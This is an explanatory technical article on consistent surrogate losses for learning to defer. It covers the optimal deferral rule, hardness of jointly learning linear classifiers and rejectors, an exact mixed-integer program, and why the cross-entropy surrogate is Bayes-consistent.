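# Consistent surrogate losses for jointly learning a classifier and a deferral rule

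## The problem: a classifier that can hand a decision to an expert

Learning to defer is an area of machine learning that studies classifiers able to pass the decision on any input to an outside expert. The expert may be a person, such as a doctor or a content moderator, or a larger and more expensive model. Training such a system means learning both how to classify and when to defer. Much of the theory concerns which loss function to use for this training, because the obvious choice, the error rate of the whole system, is intractable to minimize directly.

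*Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang et al., 2023) uses the example of a model that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays and shares the work with a radiologist. Each training record is a triple $(x, y, m)$, where $x$ is the image, $y$ is the correct label, and $m$ is the radiologist's reading. The label and the reading are distinct even when both come from people. For example, $y$ might be the consensus of three or more radiologists, and $m$ the opinion of one who took no part in that consensus. The radiologist may also have read the patient's medical records, which the model never sees. One reason to hand over the whole decision, instead of showing the radiologist the model's opinion, is that people tend to over-rely on a model's opinion when it is wrong.

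The system has two parts. A classifier $h$ maps each input to one of $K$ classes. A rejector $r$, also called a deferral rule, looks at the same input and outputs 0 if the classifier should answer and 1 if the expert should. The expert stays fixed throughout, and the rejector has to decide before seeing what the expert would say. On one case the pair incurs the deferral loss

$$L_{\text{def}}=\begin{cases}\mathbf 1[h(x)\ne y] & \text{if the classifier answers, } r(x)=0,\\ \mathbf 1[m\ne y]+c & \text{if the expert answers, } r(x)=1,\end{cases}$$

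where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and $c\geq 0$ is an optional charge for the expert's time. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, allow any deferral cost between 0 and 1 that depends on the input and the label, which includes this one after rescaling.

With $c=0$, the average deferral loss is the system's error rate, and one minus that is its system accuracy. Coverage is the share of inputs that the classifier answers. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* (2023) reports both for detecting signs of acute respiratory distress syndrome on chest X-rays. Physicians alone had an accuracy of 0.808 and the model alone 0.847. When the model read each image first and passed on the ones it was unsure of, system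 accuracy was 0.869, and coverage could be as high as 79%. The size of the gain over the model alone is uncertain because the two confidence intervals overlap widely. Coverage is an average, so it can hide differences in how often each class is deferred. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) reports that deferral falls disproportionately on the minority class at all coverage levels.

### The best possible rule

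In the X-ray study the model deferred when it was unsure, whether or not the physician was any better on those images. The best rule has to weigh both. Let $\eta_y(x)$ be the probability that the label is $y$ given $x$, and let $a(x)$ be the probability that the expert is right given $x$. If $h$ and $r$ can be any functions at all, their values at one input put no constraint on their values at another, so it is enough to minimize the expected loss at each $x$ separately. Answering with class $k$ costs $1-\eta_k(x)$ on average, which is smallest for the likeliest class. Deferring costs $1-a(x)+c$. The minimizer is therefore

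$$h^*(x)=\arg\max_y \eta_y(x),\qquad r^*(x)=1 \text{ exactly when } \max_y \eta_y(x)\le a(x)-c.$$

This is the Bayes rule, the decision rule with the lowest expected loss when the true probabilities are known. When options tie, either is optimal. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) state it for $c=0$, where the rule is to predict the most likely class unless the expert is at least as likely to be right.

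Suppose an input has three possible classes with probabilities $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$, and an expert is right with probability 0.6. The classifier's best answer is class 1, which is wrong half the time. The expert is wrong 40% of the time, so the best rule defers. A deferral cost of 0.1 would make the two options equal, and any higher cost would make the classifier the better choice.

Any answer based on $x$ alone, even a random one, is right with probability at most 0.5, so an expert who saw only $x$ could not reach 0.6 on this input. If the classifier is the best possible, deferral can raise accuracy only when the expert knows something that $x$ leaves out, like the medical records. Deferral can also raise accuracy when the classifier falls short of the best possible because it had too little data or belongs to too simple a family of models.

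The reject option, which Chow analyzed in 1970, is an older form of deferral without an expert. The classifier can decline to answer at a fixed cost $c$. Predicting the most likely class is wrong with probability $1-\max_y\eta_y(x)$, so the classifier should reject when this is at least $c$, or equivalently when $\max_y\eta_y(x)\le 1-c$. In the three-class example, a cost of 0.4 leads to rejection because the largest class probability, 0.5, is below 0.6. At $c=0$ the system would reject everything. With two classes, rejecting has no benefit once $c$ reaches one half, because a random guess is wrong only half the time.

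Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) introduced the name "learning to defer" in *Predict Responsibly*. They proved that if the outside decision-maker has the same loss on every example, the deferral objective becomes the rejection objective, with that loss included in the constant penalty for rejecting. But real experts are more accurate on some examples than on others. Madras and colleagues imagine a melanoma detector that is poor at spotting non-pigmented tumors, backed by a doctor who is even worse at them. A reject option would pass those cases to the doctor because the model is unsure, while the deferral rule would keep them.

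### Why train the two parts together

The Bayes rule compares two probabilities, which suggests estimating each one separately. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, did this for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from photographs of the retina. They trained a diagnostic network, then two small networks to estimate how likely the doctors and the diagnostic network were to make a mistake on each image. Each image went to whichever had the lower estimated chance of error. Doctors alone had an error rate of about 5.5%, full automation about 4%, and the best division of the images about 3.5%. Some of the improvement over full automation came from doctors having fewer images to grade, which allowed several of them to look at each one.

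Later work uses a simple form of this method as a baseline:

1. Train a classifier on the labels, ignoring the expert.
2. Train a second model to predict whether the expert's answer matches the label.
3. Defer when the second model's probability is higher than the classifier's confidence in its own answer.

With unlimited data and model capacity, the classifier's confidence converges to $\max_y\eta_y(x)$ and the second model's output to $a(x)$, so comparing them reproduces the Bayes rule. But when the classifier comes from a limited family, training it alone wastes some of its capacity on inputs that the expert will answer anyway.

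Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with two groups of data and linear models, which can only draw a straight boundary. The expert classifies the larger group perfectly. Part of that group needs a complicated curved boundary, and another part cannot be separated using $x$ alone because the expert relies on side information. A straight line does well on the smaller group. A classifier trained alone minimizes average error over both groups, so it will probably separate neither properly. Joint training can leave the larger group to the expert. The classifier then fits the smaller group, the rejector draws a line between the groups, and in this example the linear pair reaches the Bayes error.

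The rejector also needs to be its own function, not just a threshold on the classifier's confidence. Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri showed this for the reject option in *Learning with Rejection* (2016). In their example, inputs lie on a line and the classifier switches its answer at a point $\theta$, while the inputs worth rejecting all lie to the left of some other point. A rule based on the classifier's confidence rejects a band centered on $\theta$, and no band width gives the right region.

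Joint training can find a better classifier and deferral rule than the confidence comparison, but whether it does depends on the loss. In 2020 Mozannar and Sontag ran 200 random versions of a two-group problem with linear models. Their jointly trained system beat the confidence comparison by an average of 6.39 percentage points of system accuracy (95% interval 3.71 to 9.06) and matched an oracle that knew the groups. But this was only for a variant of their loss that ignored the true label on every case the expert got right. Variants that kept some weight on those labels did no better than the confidence comparison, because the linear model was still being fitted to cases it should have left to the expert. In 2023 Mozannar, Lang and colleagues tested synthetic data on which some linear classifier and deferral rule together made no errors. Neither the confidence comparison nor the earlier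 joint losses got near zero error.

Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, put bounds on what is at stake. They compare training both parts together with fixing the classifier first and fitting the rejector to it. (The survey *AI, Meet Human* (2024) calls these joint and staged learning; other papers say single-stage and two-stage.) Their measure of a model family's complexity is its VC dimension $d$, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. For two classes, and assuming each approach finds its optimum, the worst-case gap $\Delta$ in system error satisfies

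$$\frac{1}{d(\mathcal H)+1}\;\le\;\Delta\;\le\;\frac{d(\mathcal R)}{d(\mathcal H)},$$

where $\mathcal H$ is the family of classifiers and $\mathcal R$ the family of rejectors. The lower bound holds for every pair of families, while the upper bound is for the most favorable families of the given complexity. For linear classifiers on ten features, $d(\mathcal H)=11$, so some combination of data and expert makes staged learning at least 8.3 percentage points worse. If the rejector is equally complex, the upper bound is 1 and rules nothing out. It becomes informative when the classifier family is much richer than the rejector family, and then it says that training the classifier without the expert loses little.

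This is a worst-case result, but a 2022 experiment by Charusaie and colleagues was consistent with it. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, the advantage of joint training shrank as they enlarged the classifier. They also found that staged learning was more accurate when few images had an expert's prediction. Such predictions are expensive to collect, and a classifier that trains alone can also use labeled images that no expert has looked at.

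### Scores, softmax and surrogate losses

The deferral loss is a poor choice for jointly training the classifier and the deferral rule, because it jumps between values instead of changing smoothly, and minimizing it is computationally hard even for linear models. The error rate in ordinary classification has a similar problem. The usual solution is to minimize a surrogate loss that is easier to optimize, and this is also the starting point for deferral.

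A neural network or linear model gives each class a real-valued score $g_y(x)$ and predicts the class with the highest score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one,

$$p_y(x)=\frac{\exp(g_y(x))}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(g_k(x))},$$

and the cross-entropy loss on a case with label $y$ is $-\log p_y(x)$. The loss is near zero when the model puts almost all its probability on the right class, and it grows without limit as that probability goes to zero. It is smooth in the scores, so gradient methods can reduce it step by step.

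The average cross-entropy at a given $x$ is $-\sum_y \eta_y(x)\log p_y(x)$, which is smallest when $p_y(x)=\eta_y(x)$ for every class. In the three-class example, the minimum is about 1.03 (in natural logarithms), at $p=(0.5,0.3,0.2)$, compared with 1.10 for equal probabilities. At the minimum, class 1 has the highest score, so the model also makes the prediction with the lowest error rate, even though training never used the error rate. Cross-entropy is in this sense a surrogate loss, an easier loss that is minimized in the hope of also minimizing the real target. For a well-chosen surrogate, minimizing the surrogate provably minimizes the target.

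Extending the idea to a classifier with a rejector took several years. In 2016, Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri trained the two functions together, using convex surrogates for two classes and a fixed rejection cost, and did the same with boosting in *Boosting with Abstention*. Ni, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019) tried to extend the approach to more classes in *On the Calibration of Multiclass Classification with Rejection*. They found that the rejector that minimizes their natural multiclass losses depends on how probability is divided among the less likely classes, whereas the best rejector depends only on the largest class probability. With exponential losses, three classes and a rejection cost of 0.2, correct behavior would require the ratio of two constants in the loss to be both 4 and about 6.7. In their experiments, thresholding the confidence of a cross-entropy classifier worked better,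 and they left open whether any loss for training the two functions together could succeed.

Mozannar and Sontag avoid the obstacle by dropping the separate rejector function. They add a "defer" label, written $\perp$, to the $K$ classes and train a single model to score all $K+1$ labels. If the defer score $g_\perp(x)$ is at least as high as every class score, the system defers; otherwise it predicts the class with the highest score. The deferral loss is then $\mathbf 1[k\neq y]$ for choosing class $k$ and $\mathbf 1[m\neq y]+c$ for choosing $\perp$.

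Ordinary cross-entropy still does not apply directly, because no training case has "defer" as its correct label. The data do show whether the expert was right. In the three-class example, the three classes and the expert are right with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.6. These add up to 1.6 because the expert and one of the classes can be right on the same case. Softmax outputs must sum to one, so they cannot match these probabilities. A surrogate for deferral therefore has to rescale them or treat the defer score differently, while still giving the highest score to the option most likely to be right.

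## Why the system's error cannot be minimized directly

Minimizing the error rate of a deferral system is difficult because the 0-1 loss is discontinuous and because the search runs over pairs of functions. The second difficulty is separate from the first, since the joint search is hard even on data where the 0-1 loss would be easy to minimize for a single classifier. Papers on deferral often mention only the loss. For example, *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) gives the loss's non-convexity as the reason for using surrogates.

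Linear models make it possible to separate the two difficulties. With two classes, a linear classifier computes a weighted sum $w^\top x$ of the features and chooses the class by its sign, so the inputs assigned to each class form a halfspace. A small change in $w$ usually changes no answers, so the training error stays flat until the boundary crosses a data point, and then it jumps. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and can't be used to improve $w$.

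This does not matter if some linear classifier gets every training case right. With labels $-1$ and $+1$, we can scale the weights $w$ of such a classifier so that $y_i w^\top x_i\ge 1$ for every case $i$. These inequalities are linear in $w$, so linear programming finds a solution in polynomial time.

If no linear classifier is perfect, the discontinuity does matter. Khot and Saket (2008), in *On Hardness of Learning Intersection of Two Halfspaces*, cite a theorem that two other groups proved independently. Under this theorem, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably find a halfspace that correctly classifies noticeably more than half of the points, even when some halfspace correctly classifies all but a tiny fraction. P is the class of problems that polynomial-time algorithms can solve, and NP is the class whose solutions they can check. Most computer scientists believe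 the two differ. Exact algorithms exist but are slow. The one in *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem* (He and Little, 2023) takes time of order $N^{D+1}$ for $N$ cases and $D$ features.

With a rejector added, linear programming can no longer find a perfect classifier-rejector pair, even when one exists. If the expert is wrong on a case, the rejector must keep the case and the classifier must get it right, which gives two linear inequalities. If the expert is right, either the rejector must defer or the classifier must be right. A linear program cannot express this either/or condition, because it requires all of its inequalities to hold. If the expert is right on $k$ cases, there are $2^k$ ways to choose which inequality to impose on each.

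### The hardness theorem

Mozannar and colleagues proved in 2023 that, unless NP = RP, no efficient method avoids this search in general. Even when the data has only two labels and some linear classifier and linear rejector together have zero system error, no polynomial-time algorithm is guaranteed to find a linear classifier and linear rejector with system error at most $1/2-\epsilon$, for any constant $\epsilon>0$. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems that fast randomized algorithms can solve with errors in one direction only, and most researchers believe that NP is larger.

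A system that never defers and always answers with the more common label achieves an error of one half. So no efficient algorithm can be guaranteed to beat this trivial system by any fixed amount, even when a perfect pair of classifier and deferral rule exists.

The proof is a reduction from another problem, learning an intersection of two halfspaces. Here each point has label 1 if it lies in both of two unknown halfspaces and label 0 otherwise, and the task is to find two halfspaces that reproduce the labels. Let $g_1(x)$ and $g_2(x)$ be 1 inside the respective halfspace and 0 outside. To turn this into a deferral problem, Mozannar and colleagues add an expert who answers 0 on every case. They then set

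$$h(x)=g_1(x),\qquad r(x)=1-g_2(x).$$

The complement of a halfspace is also a halfspace, so the classifier and the rejector are both linear. There are four cases to check:

| $g_1(x)$ | $g_2(x)$ | Answer of the intersection | $r(x)$ | Who answers | Answer of the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | classifier | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | classifier | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | expert | 0 |
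| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | expert | 0 |

The two answers agree in every row, so they are both right or both wrong for any true label. If a perfect intersection exists, so does a perfect deferral pair. Conversely, any linear pair $(h,r)$ gives halfspaces $g_1=h$ and $g_2=1-r$ with the same error. An efficient algorithm for deferral would therefore learn intersections of two halfspaces.

The intersection problem is ambiguous because each point with label 0 lies outside at least one halfspace, but the label does not show which. In *Learning Functions of Halfspaces*, Alman, Patel and Servedio (2026) call this the "credit assignment problem" and say it has long been recognized as the source of the difficulty. In the deferral version, the ambiguous points are exactly the cases that the expert gets right, where either the classifier or the expert could supply the correct answer.

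Khot and Saket proved that the intersection problem is hard. They start from Label Cover, the problem of assigning labels to a graph's vertices to satisfy a constraint on each edge. It is NP-hard to distinguish graphs with a labeling that satisfies every edge from graphs where no labeling satisfies more than a small fraction of them. They use a randomized construction to convert a graph into a set of labeled points. If some labeling satisfies every edge, an intersection of two halfspaces classifies all the points correctly. If every labeling fails on most edges, then with probability at least 9/10 no function of up to $\ell$ halfspaces correctly classifies more than a fraction $1/2+\epsilon$ of the points, where $\ell$ can be any constant. An efficient learner could therefore distinguish the two kinds of graph. The condition involves RP because the construction is randomized. For the stricter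 goal of exactly zero error, Mozannar and colleagues use a 1988 result by Blum and Rivest, which assumes only that P ≠ NP.

Mozannar and colleagues also proved that the problem is hard when the best linear pair makes a few errors. In this proof the expert is always wrong, so deferring never helps and the task is to fit one halfspace to noisy data. The difficulty here comes from the 0-1 loss alone, whereas in the theorem for perfect pairs it comes from the joint search. De and colleagues proved in 2020 that a related problem, linear regression with some training cases assigned to humans, is also NP-hard.

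### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem is about worst-case data. Its proof uses artificially constructed points and, for convenience, an expert who always answers 0. Real data may be much easier. The number of features also has to grow for the problem to be hard. With $d$ features, a hyperplane can split $n$ points in only about $n^d$ ways, so for a fixed $d$ an algorithm could try every pair of splits in polynomial time, though this is impractical for more than a few features.

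The problem can remain hard even when no point lies very close to a boundary. Khot and Saket note that their construction still works if the margin, the distance from a boundary to the nearest point, shrinks only polynomially as the problem grows.

The theorem also requires the algorithm to output a linear classifier and a linear rejector, a restriction known as proper learning. This restriction matters because a slightly richer model makes these particular datasets easy. In Khot and Saket's construction, the two halfspaces have parallel boundaries and the points with label 1 lie between them. A quadratic function can describe that strip, and linear programming can find a suitable one efficiently. In the deferral version, a quadratic classifier that never deferred would have zero error.

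It is still unknown whether a polynomial-time algorithm can learn an intersection of two halfspaces when it may output any kind of function. Tiegel (2024), in *Improved Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces*, proved hardness in this freer setting under standard assumptions about lattice problems, but only when the number of halfspaces grows faster than $\log\log N$ in dimension $N$. For two halfspaces with margin $\gamma$ in $d$ dimensions, Diakonikolas, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intersections of Two Margin Halfspaces under Factorizable Distributions*, give the running time of the best known general algorithms as $d^{O(\log 1/\gamma)}$, somewhat more than polynomial. Without a margin, Alman and colleagues found the first algorithm whose running time is less than exponential in the dimension $n$. For any function of $k$ halfspaces, it takes about

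$$2^{\sqrt n\,(\log n)^{O(k)}}$$

steps. The algorithm combines many weak rules into one predictor, so it does not contradict the hardness of finding two halfspaces. It also does not directly provide a deferral system, because the reduction turns intersection problems into deferral problems and not the reverse.

The theorem does not apply to unrestricted functions, which need no joint search because the Bayes rule can be worked out separately at each input. It also does not directly apply to deep networks. But linear models are common in deferral, because expert predictions are expensive, so datasets are often small and favor simple models. Practitioners also often train only the last layer of a pretrained network, which is linear.

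### The limit on convex surrogates

The theorem limits what any surrogate loss can achieve. A surrogate is jointly convex if it is a convex function of all the weights of the classifier and rejector together. Every local minimum of such a surrogate is a global minimum, and if the surrogate is well-behaved, standard algorithms can get very close to it in polynomial time.

Suppose that nearly minimizing some jointly convex surrogate always produced a pair with low system error whenever a perfect linear pair existed. Minimizing that surrogate would then be an efficient algorithm for the problem in the theorem. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that no jointly convex surrogate can provably solve the realizable linear case, again assuming that NP and RP differ.

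This argument does not quite cover the surrogates in use. The theorem is about rejectors that are single halfspaces, but with two classes plus the defer label, a linear model has three scores, and the region where the defer score is highest is an intersection of two halfspaces. Khot and Saket's result covers this case. If the expert always answers 0, the system's answer depends only on three comparisons between scores, each of which defines a halfspace, and their result applies to functions of any constant number of halfspaces. A perfect solution also still exists, because three linear scores can reproduce any linear classifier and rejector on a finite dataset if the class scores are small enough relative to the defer score.

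A designer therefore has to give up either joint convexity or the guarantee for realizable linear data. The cross-entropy surrogate of Mozannar and Sontag is convex, so there must be realizable data on which it fails. Mozannar and colleagues gave up joint convexity in their "realizable surrogate", which is convex in each score separately but not in all the scores together. Its global minimum corresponds to a perfect classifier and deferral rule when such a pair exists, but gradient descent could get stuck elsewhere. Even so, gradient descent reached zero training error in their 2023 experiments on realizable linear data. The same limit applies to the losses that Mao, Mohri and Zhong introduced in 2024.

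### An exact mixed-integer program

With linear models and a small dataset, one can minimize the training error directly, without a surrogate. Mozannar and colleagues do this with a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Such programs can take exponential time to solve in the worst case, but commercial solvers often handle moderately large ones.

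Let $w$ and $v$ be the weights of the classifier and the rejector, with labels again $-1$ and $+1$. Each training case has a binary variable $r_i$, equal to 1 if the system defers, and a binary variable $t_i$, which records whether the classifier is wrong. The system makes an error through its classifier when $(1-r_i)t_i=1$. This product of two variables is not linear, but for binary values

$$(1-r_i)\,t_i=\max(0,\;t_i-r_i).$$

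Both sides are 1 when $t_i=1$ and $r_i=0$, and 0 in the other three cases. A continuous variable $\phi_i$ can therefore replace the product if it is at least $t_i-r_i$ and at least 0, because minimization will push it down to the larger of the two. The full program is

$$\begin{aligned}
\min\;&\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\phi_i+\mathbf 1[m_i\ne y_i]\,r_i\big)\\
\text{subject to}\;\;&\phi_i\ge t_i-r_i,\quad \phi_i\ge 0,\\
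&K_h t_i\ge \gamma_h-y_i\,w^\top x_i,\\
&K_r(r_i-1)+\gamma_r r_i\;\le\; v^\top x_i\;\le\; K_r r_i+\gamma_r(r_i-1).
\end{aligned}$$

The constraint on $t_i$ forces $t_i=1$ when the classifier is wrong, because $\gamma_h-y_iw^\top x_i$ is then positive. The last line requires the rejector's score $v^\top x_i$ to lie between $-K_r$ and $-\gamma_r$ if $r_i=0$, and between $\gamma_r$ and $K_r$ if $r_i=1$.

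These constraints rest on a margin assumption. On every training case, the optimal weights must satisfy

$$\gamma_h\le |w^\top x_i|\le K_h-\gamma_h,\qquad \gamma_r\le |v^\top x_i|\le K_r-\gamma_r,$$

with all the constants positive. The upper limits are easy to meet by scaling the features and bounding the weights. The exact margins need not be known, since any smaller positive values also work. They cannot be zero, because then $v=0$ would satisfy the rejector constraints for any choice of the $r_i$.

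The program has $2n$ binary variables, $n+2d$ continuous variables and $4n$ constraints. For 1,000 cases with 30 features, that is 2,000 binary variables, 1,060 continuous variables and 4,000 constraints. The program applies even when no perfect pair exists. A version for more than two classes adds binary variables that compare the score of the correct class with each of the others.

Further requirements can be added as linear constraints. The constraint $\sum_i r_i/n\le\beta$ limits deferral to a share $\beta$ of the training cases, which keeps coverage at $1-\beta$ or higher. For equal error rates in two demographic groups, Mozannar and colleagues require the average of $\phi_i+\mathbf 1[m_i\ne y_i]\,r_i$ to be the same in both. But $\phi_i$ has only lower limits, so the solver could satisfy this constraint without equal error rates by artificially raising $\phi_i$ in the group with fewer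 errors. Linear upper limits on $\phi_i$, together with a constraint that forces $t_i$ to be 0 when the classifier is right, would prevent this.

Charusaie and Samadi (2024), in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, proved that finding the best deterministic rule under a limit on how often the system defers is NP-hard, even with no restriction on the classifier or rejector. Their proof uses the knapsack problem, where the goal is to pack the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. Suppose the expert is always right and the classifier is wrong with probability $\ell_i$ on an input that occurs with probability $p_i$. Deferring that input uses $p_i$ of the deferral allowance and reduces the system error by $p_i\ell_i$.

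For example, suppose the system can defer at most 50% of cases. Input A makes up 30% of cases, and the classifier is wrong on half of them. Inputs B and C each make up 25%, with an error rate of 40%, and the classifier is always right on the rest. Deferring A removes 15 percentage points of error but leaves no room for B or C. Deferring B and C removes 20 points, the most a deterministic rule can remove. A randomized rule can remove 23 points by always deferring A and deferring B 80% of the time. Charusaie and Samadi show that allowing randomization turns the general problem into a linear program. In this simple setting, a deterministic rule can also defer inputs from highest error rate to lowest and stop when the next one doesn't fit. This loses at most the benefit of deferring that one input, so the hardness has little practical effect when every input is rare.

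### How the exact program performed

In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues tested the program on synthetic data. They drew two random halfspaces, one as the ideal classifier and the other as the ideal rejector. When this pair had zero error, the program reached zero training error for every dataset size and number of features they tried. With enough training data, both the program and the realizable surrogate also came close to zero error on new cases.

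They then added noise so that no pair was perfect. On the classifier's side of the ideal rejector, 10% of the labels were random, so even the ideal classifier was wrong on 5% of cases. The expert was wrong on 40% of cases there and on 10% on the other side. If the sides are equally large, the lowest possible system error is the average of 5% and 10%, which matches the reported optimum of 7.5%. After training on 1,000 cases, the methods had these error rates on new data:

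| Method (2023 test) | System error | Gap to the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible pair | 7.5% ± 1.0 | – |
| Exact program | 11.2% | 3.7 points |
| Realizable surrogate | 17.8% ± 1.0 | 10.3 points |
| Best earlier method (cross-entropy surrogate) | 21.4% ± 1.1 | 13.9 points |

All the methods were trained on the same amount of data, so the exact program's lead over the surrogates suggests that much of the surrogates' error came from the training objective or its optimization. The exact program's remaining gap is unsurprising, since the pair with the fewest errors on 1,000 training cases may not be the best on new ones. Mozannar and colleagues recommend tuning a penalty on the size of the weights to reduce this overfitting. The test favors the exact program in one respect, because the data were constructed so that a linear pair was the right model.

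The main obstacle to wider use is running time, which grew with the number of training cases. It also grew with the number of features until there were about as many features as cases, after which perfect solutions became easier to find. For large datasets and neural networks, training still depends on surrogates.

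## Bayes-consistency and the cross-entropy surrogate

A surrogate is useful only if lowering it also lowers the deferral loss. Bayes-consistency is the most common way to make this requirement precise. Let $R_{\text{def}}(g)$ be the expected deferral loss of a system with scores $g$, and $R_{\text{sur}}(g)$ its expected surrogate loss, both over the true distribution of cases. Let $R^*_{\text{def}}$ and $R^*_{\text{sur}}$ be the lowest values that any measurable functions can approach. (Measurable functions are a class so broad that it includes every function likely to come up in practice.) *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) gives the standard definition. A surrogate is Bayes-consistent if, for every sequence of score functions $g_1,g_2,\dots$,

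$$R_{\text{sur}}(g_n)\to R^*_{\text{sur}}\quad\text{implies}\quad R_{\text{def}}(g_n)\to R^*_{\text{def}}.$$

The definition uses a sequence because a surrogate may have no exact minimizer. Softmax outputs are always positive, so if some class has probability zero, the expected cross-entropy keeps falling as that class's score goes to minus infinity. Mozannar and Sontag use a simpler version that requires the surrogate's minimizer to make the same decision as the Bayes rule at every input.

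The guarantee covers only a search over all measurable functions, whereas a real search covers linear models or networks of some fixed size. Long and Servedio (2013) showed that this difference can matter a lot in ordinary classification. In their example, as Liu, Regol and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification*, the data are linearly separable, yet minimizing a Bayes-consistent surrogate over linear functions leaves some error, while a surrogate that is not Bayes-consistent reaches zero error. The definition also concerns the true distribution, not a finite sample, so it doesn't indicate how many cases are enough. Finally, it assumes that training has already found scores with nearly the lowest surrogate loss. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) stresses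 this last limitation, because two consistent losses can distribute their gradients over the training cases very differently.

Consistency is therefore more useful for ruling losses out than for ranking those that have it. The confidence comparison, for example, is also consistent.

### Deferral as one more class

Mozannar and Sontag derived their surrogate from cost-sensitive learning, a form of classification in which each option has its own cost on each case. Deferral fits this form if the defer label $\perp$ counts as option $K+1$. Let $C_i$ be the cost of option $i$ on a given case. If there is no charge for deferring, $C_i$ is 1 when option $i$ gives a wrong answer and 0 when it gives the right one.

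Cross-entropy needs a target to raise, not a cost to avoid, so they turn each cost into a weight by subtracting it from the largest cost on that case. The cheapest options get the most weight and the most expensive get none. The surrogate is the weighted sum of the usual log terms,

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{K+1}\Big(\max_j C_j-C_i\Big)\log p_i(x),$$

where $p_i$ is now a softmax over all $K+1$ scores. On any one case the weights take only two patterns:

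| | Weight on the true class | Weight on each other class | Weight on "defer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert wrong | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Expert right | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The sum therefore reduces to

$$L_{\text{CE}}=-\log p_y(x)-\mathbf 1[m=y]\log p_\perp(x).$$

When the expert is wrong, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy with the true label, and training on the case lowers the defer score along with the scores of the wrong classes. When the expert is right, predicting the true label and deferring are both correct, and the loss is smallest at $p_y=p_\perp=1/2$, where it equals $2\ln 2\approx 1.39$. A single such case therefore does not favor answering over deferring. The preference comes from averaging over many cases with similar inputs.

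The loss is convex in the scores because each log term is. It is also an upper bound on the deferral loss with base-2 logarithms, or with natural logarithms after dividing the loss by $\ln 2$. If the system makes a mistake, some other option scored at least as high as the true class, so $p_y\le 1/2$ and $-\log_2 p_y\ge 1$. To implement the method, a programmer adds one output to an existing network and replaces the loss function.

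### Why it is consistent

As with the Bayes rule, it is enough to minimize at each $x$ separately. Averaging the loss over the label and the expert's answer at a fixed $x$ gives

$$-\sum_{y=1}^{K}\eta_y(x)\log p_y(x)-a(x)\log p_\perp(x),$$

since the expert is right with probability $a(x)$. This looks like the expected cross-entropy from ordinary classification, except that the weights add up to $1+a(x)$ instead of 1. Mozannar and Sontag find the minimum by setting derivatives to zero. Montreuil and colleagues give a shorter argument, which divides the weights by their total to get a proper probability distribution $t$ over the $K+1$ options:

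$$t_y=\frac{\eta_y(x)}{1+a(x)},\qquad t_\perp=\frac{a(x)}{1+a(x)}.$$

The expected loss is then $1+a(x)$ times the cross-entropy between $t$ and $p$. As in ordinary classification, this is smallest when $p=t$.

All $K+1$ values have the same denominator, so they are in the same order as $\eta_1,\dots,\eta_K$ and $a$. The highest-scoring class is the most likely one, and the defer score is at least as high as every class score exactly when $a(x)\ge\max_y\eta_y(x)$. This is the Bayes rule for a deferral cost of zero.

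The argument extends to sequences. At a given $x$, the gap between the expected loss and its minimum is $(1+a)$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $p$ to $t$, which is zero only when $p = t$. As the gap shrinks, $p$ approaches $t$, so the option with the highest output must be nearly as likely to be right as the best one.

In the running example, dividing the class probabilities $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$ and the expert's 0.6 by 1.6 gives the outputs

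$$(0.3125,\;0.1875,\;0.125,\;0.375).$$

The last output is the largest, so the system defers. If the expert were right with a probability of only 0.4, the outputs would be about $(0.357, 0.214, 0.143, 0.286)$ and the system would answer with class 1. In both cases the defer output is lower than the expert's true accuracy, so it is not itself an estimate of that accuracy.

### Why earlier losses fail

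The same pointwise calculation shows what was wrong with earlier losses. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel trained their system with a mixture-of-experts loss, which averages the classifier's loss and the expert's according to how strongly the rejector favors each. In Mozannar and Sontag's version for many classes, the classifier has its own softmax $p$ over the $K$ classes and the rejector outputs a weight $w(x)$ between 0 and 1:

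$$L_{\text{mix}}=\big(1-w(x)\big)\big(-\log p_y(x)\big)+w(x)\,\mathbf 1[m\ne y].$$

For any $w<1$, the best classifier outputs are the true class probabilities. The classifier's expected loss is then the entropy $H(\eta)=-\sum_y\eta_y\log\eta_y$, and the expected loss of the system is $(1-w)H(\eta)+w(1-a)$. This is linear in $w$, so the best weight is 0 or 1, and the system defers when $H(\eta)\ge 1-a$. The Bayes rule instead defers when $1-\max_y\eta_y\ge 1-a$.

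The entropy in the running example is 1.03 in natural logarithms. An expert's chance of error is at most 1, so the minimizer of this loss would defer to any expert here, including one who is always wrong. With natural logarithms, the entropy is never less than $1-\max_y\eta_y$, so the minimizer errs only by deferring too much. Rescaling the loss would not fix this, because class probabilities of $(0.5,0.5,0)$ and $(0.5,0.25,0.25)$ require the same deferral decision but have entropies of 0.69 and 1.04.

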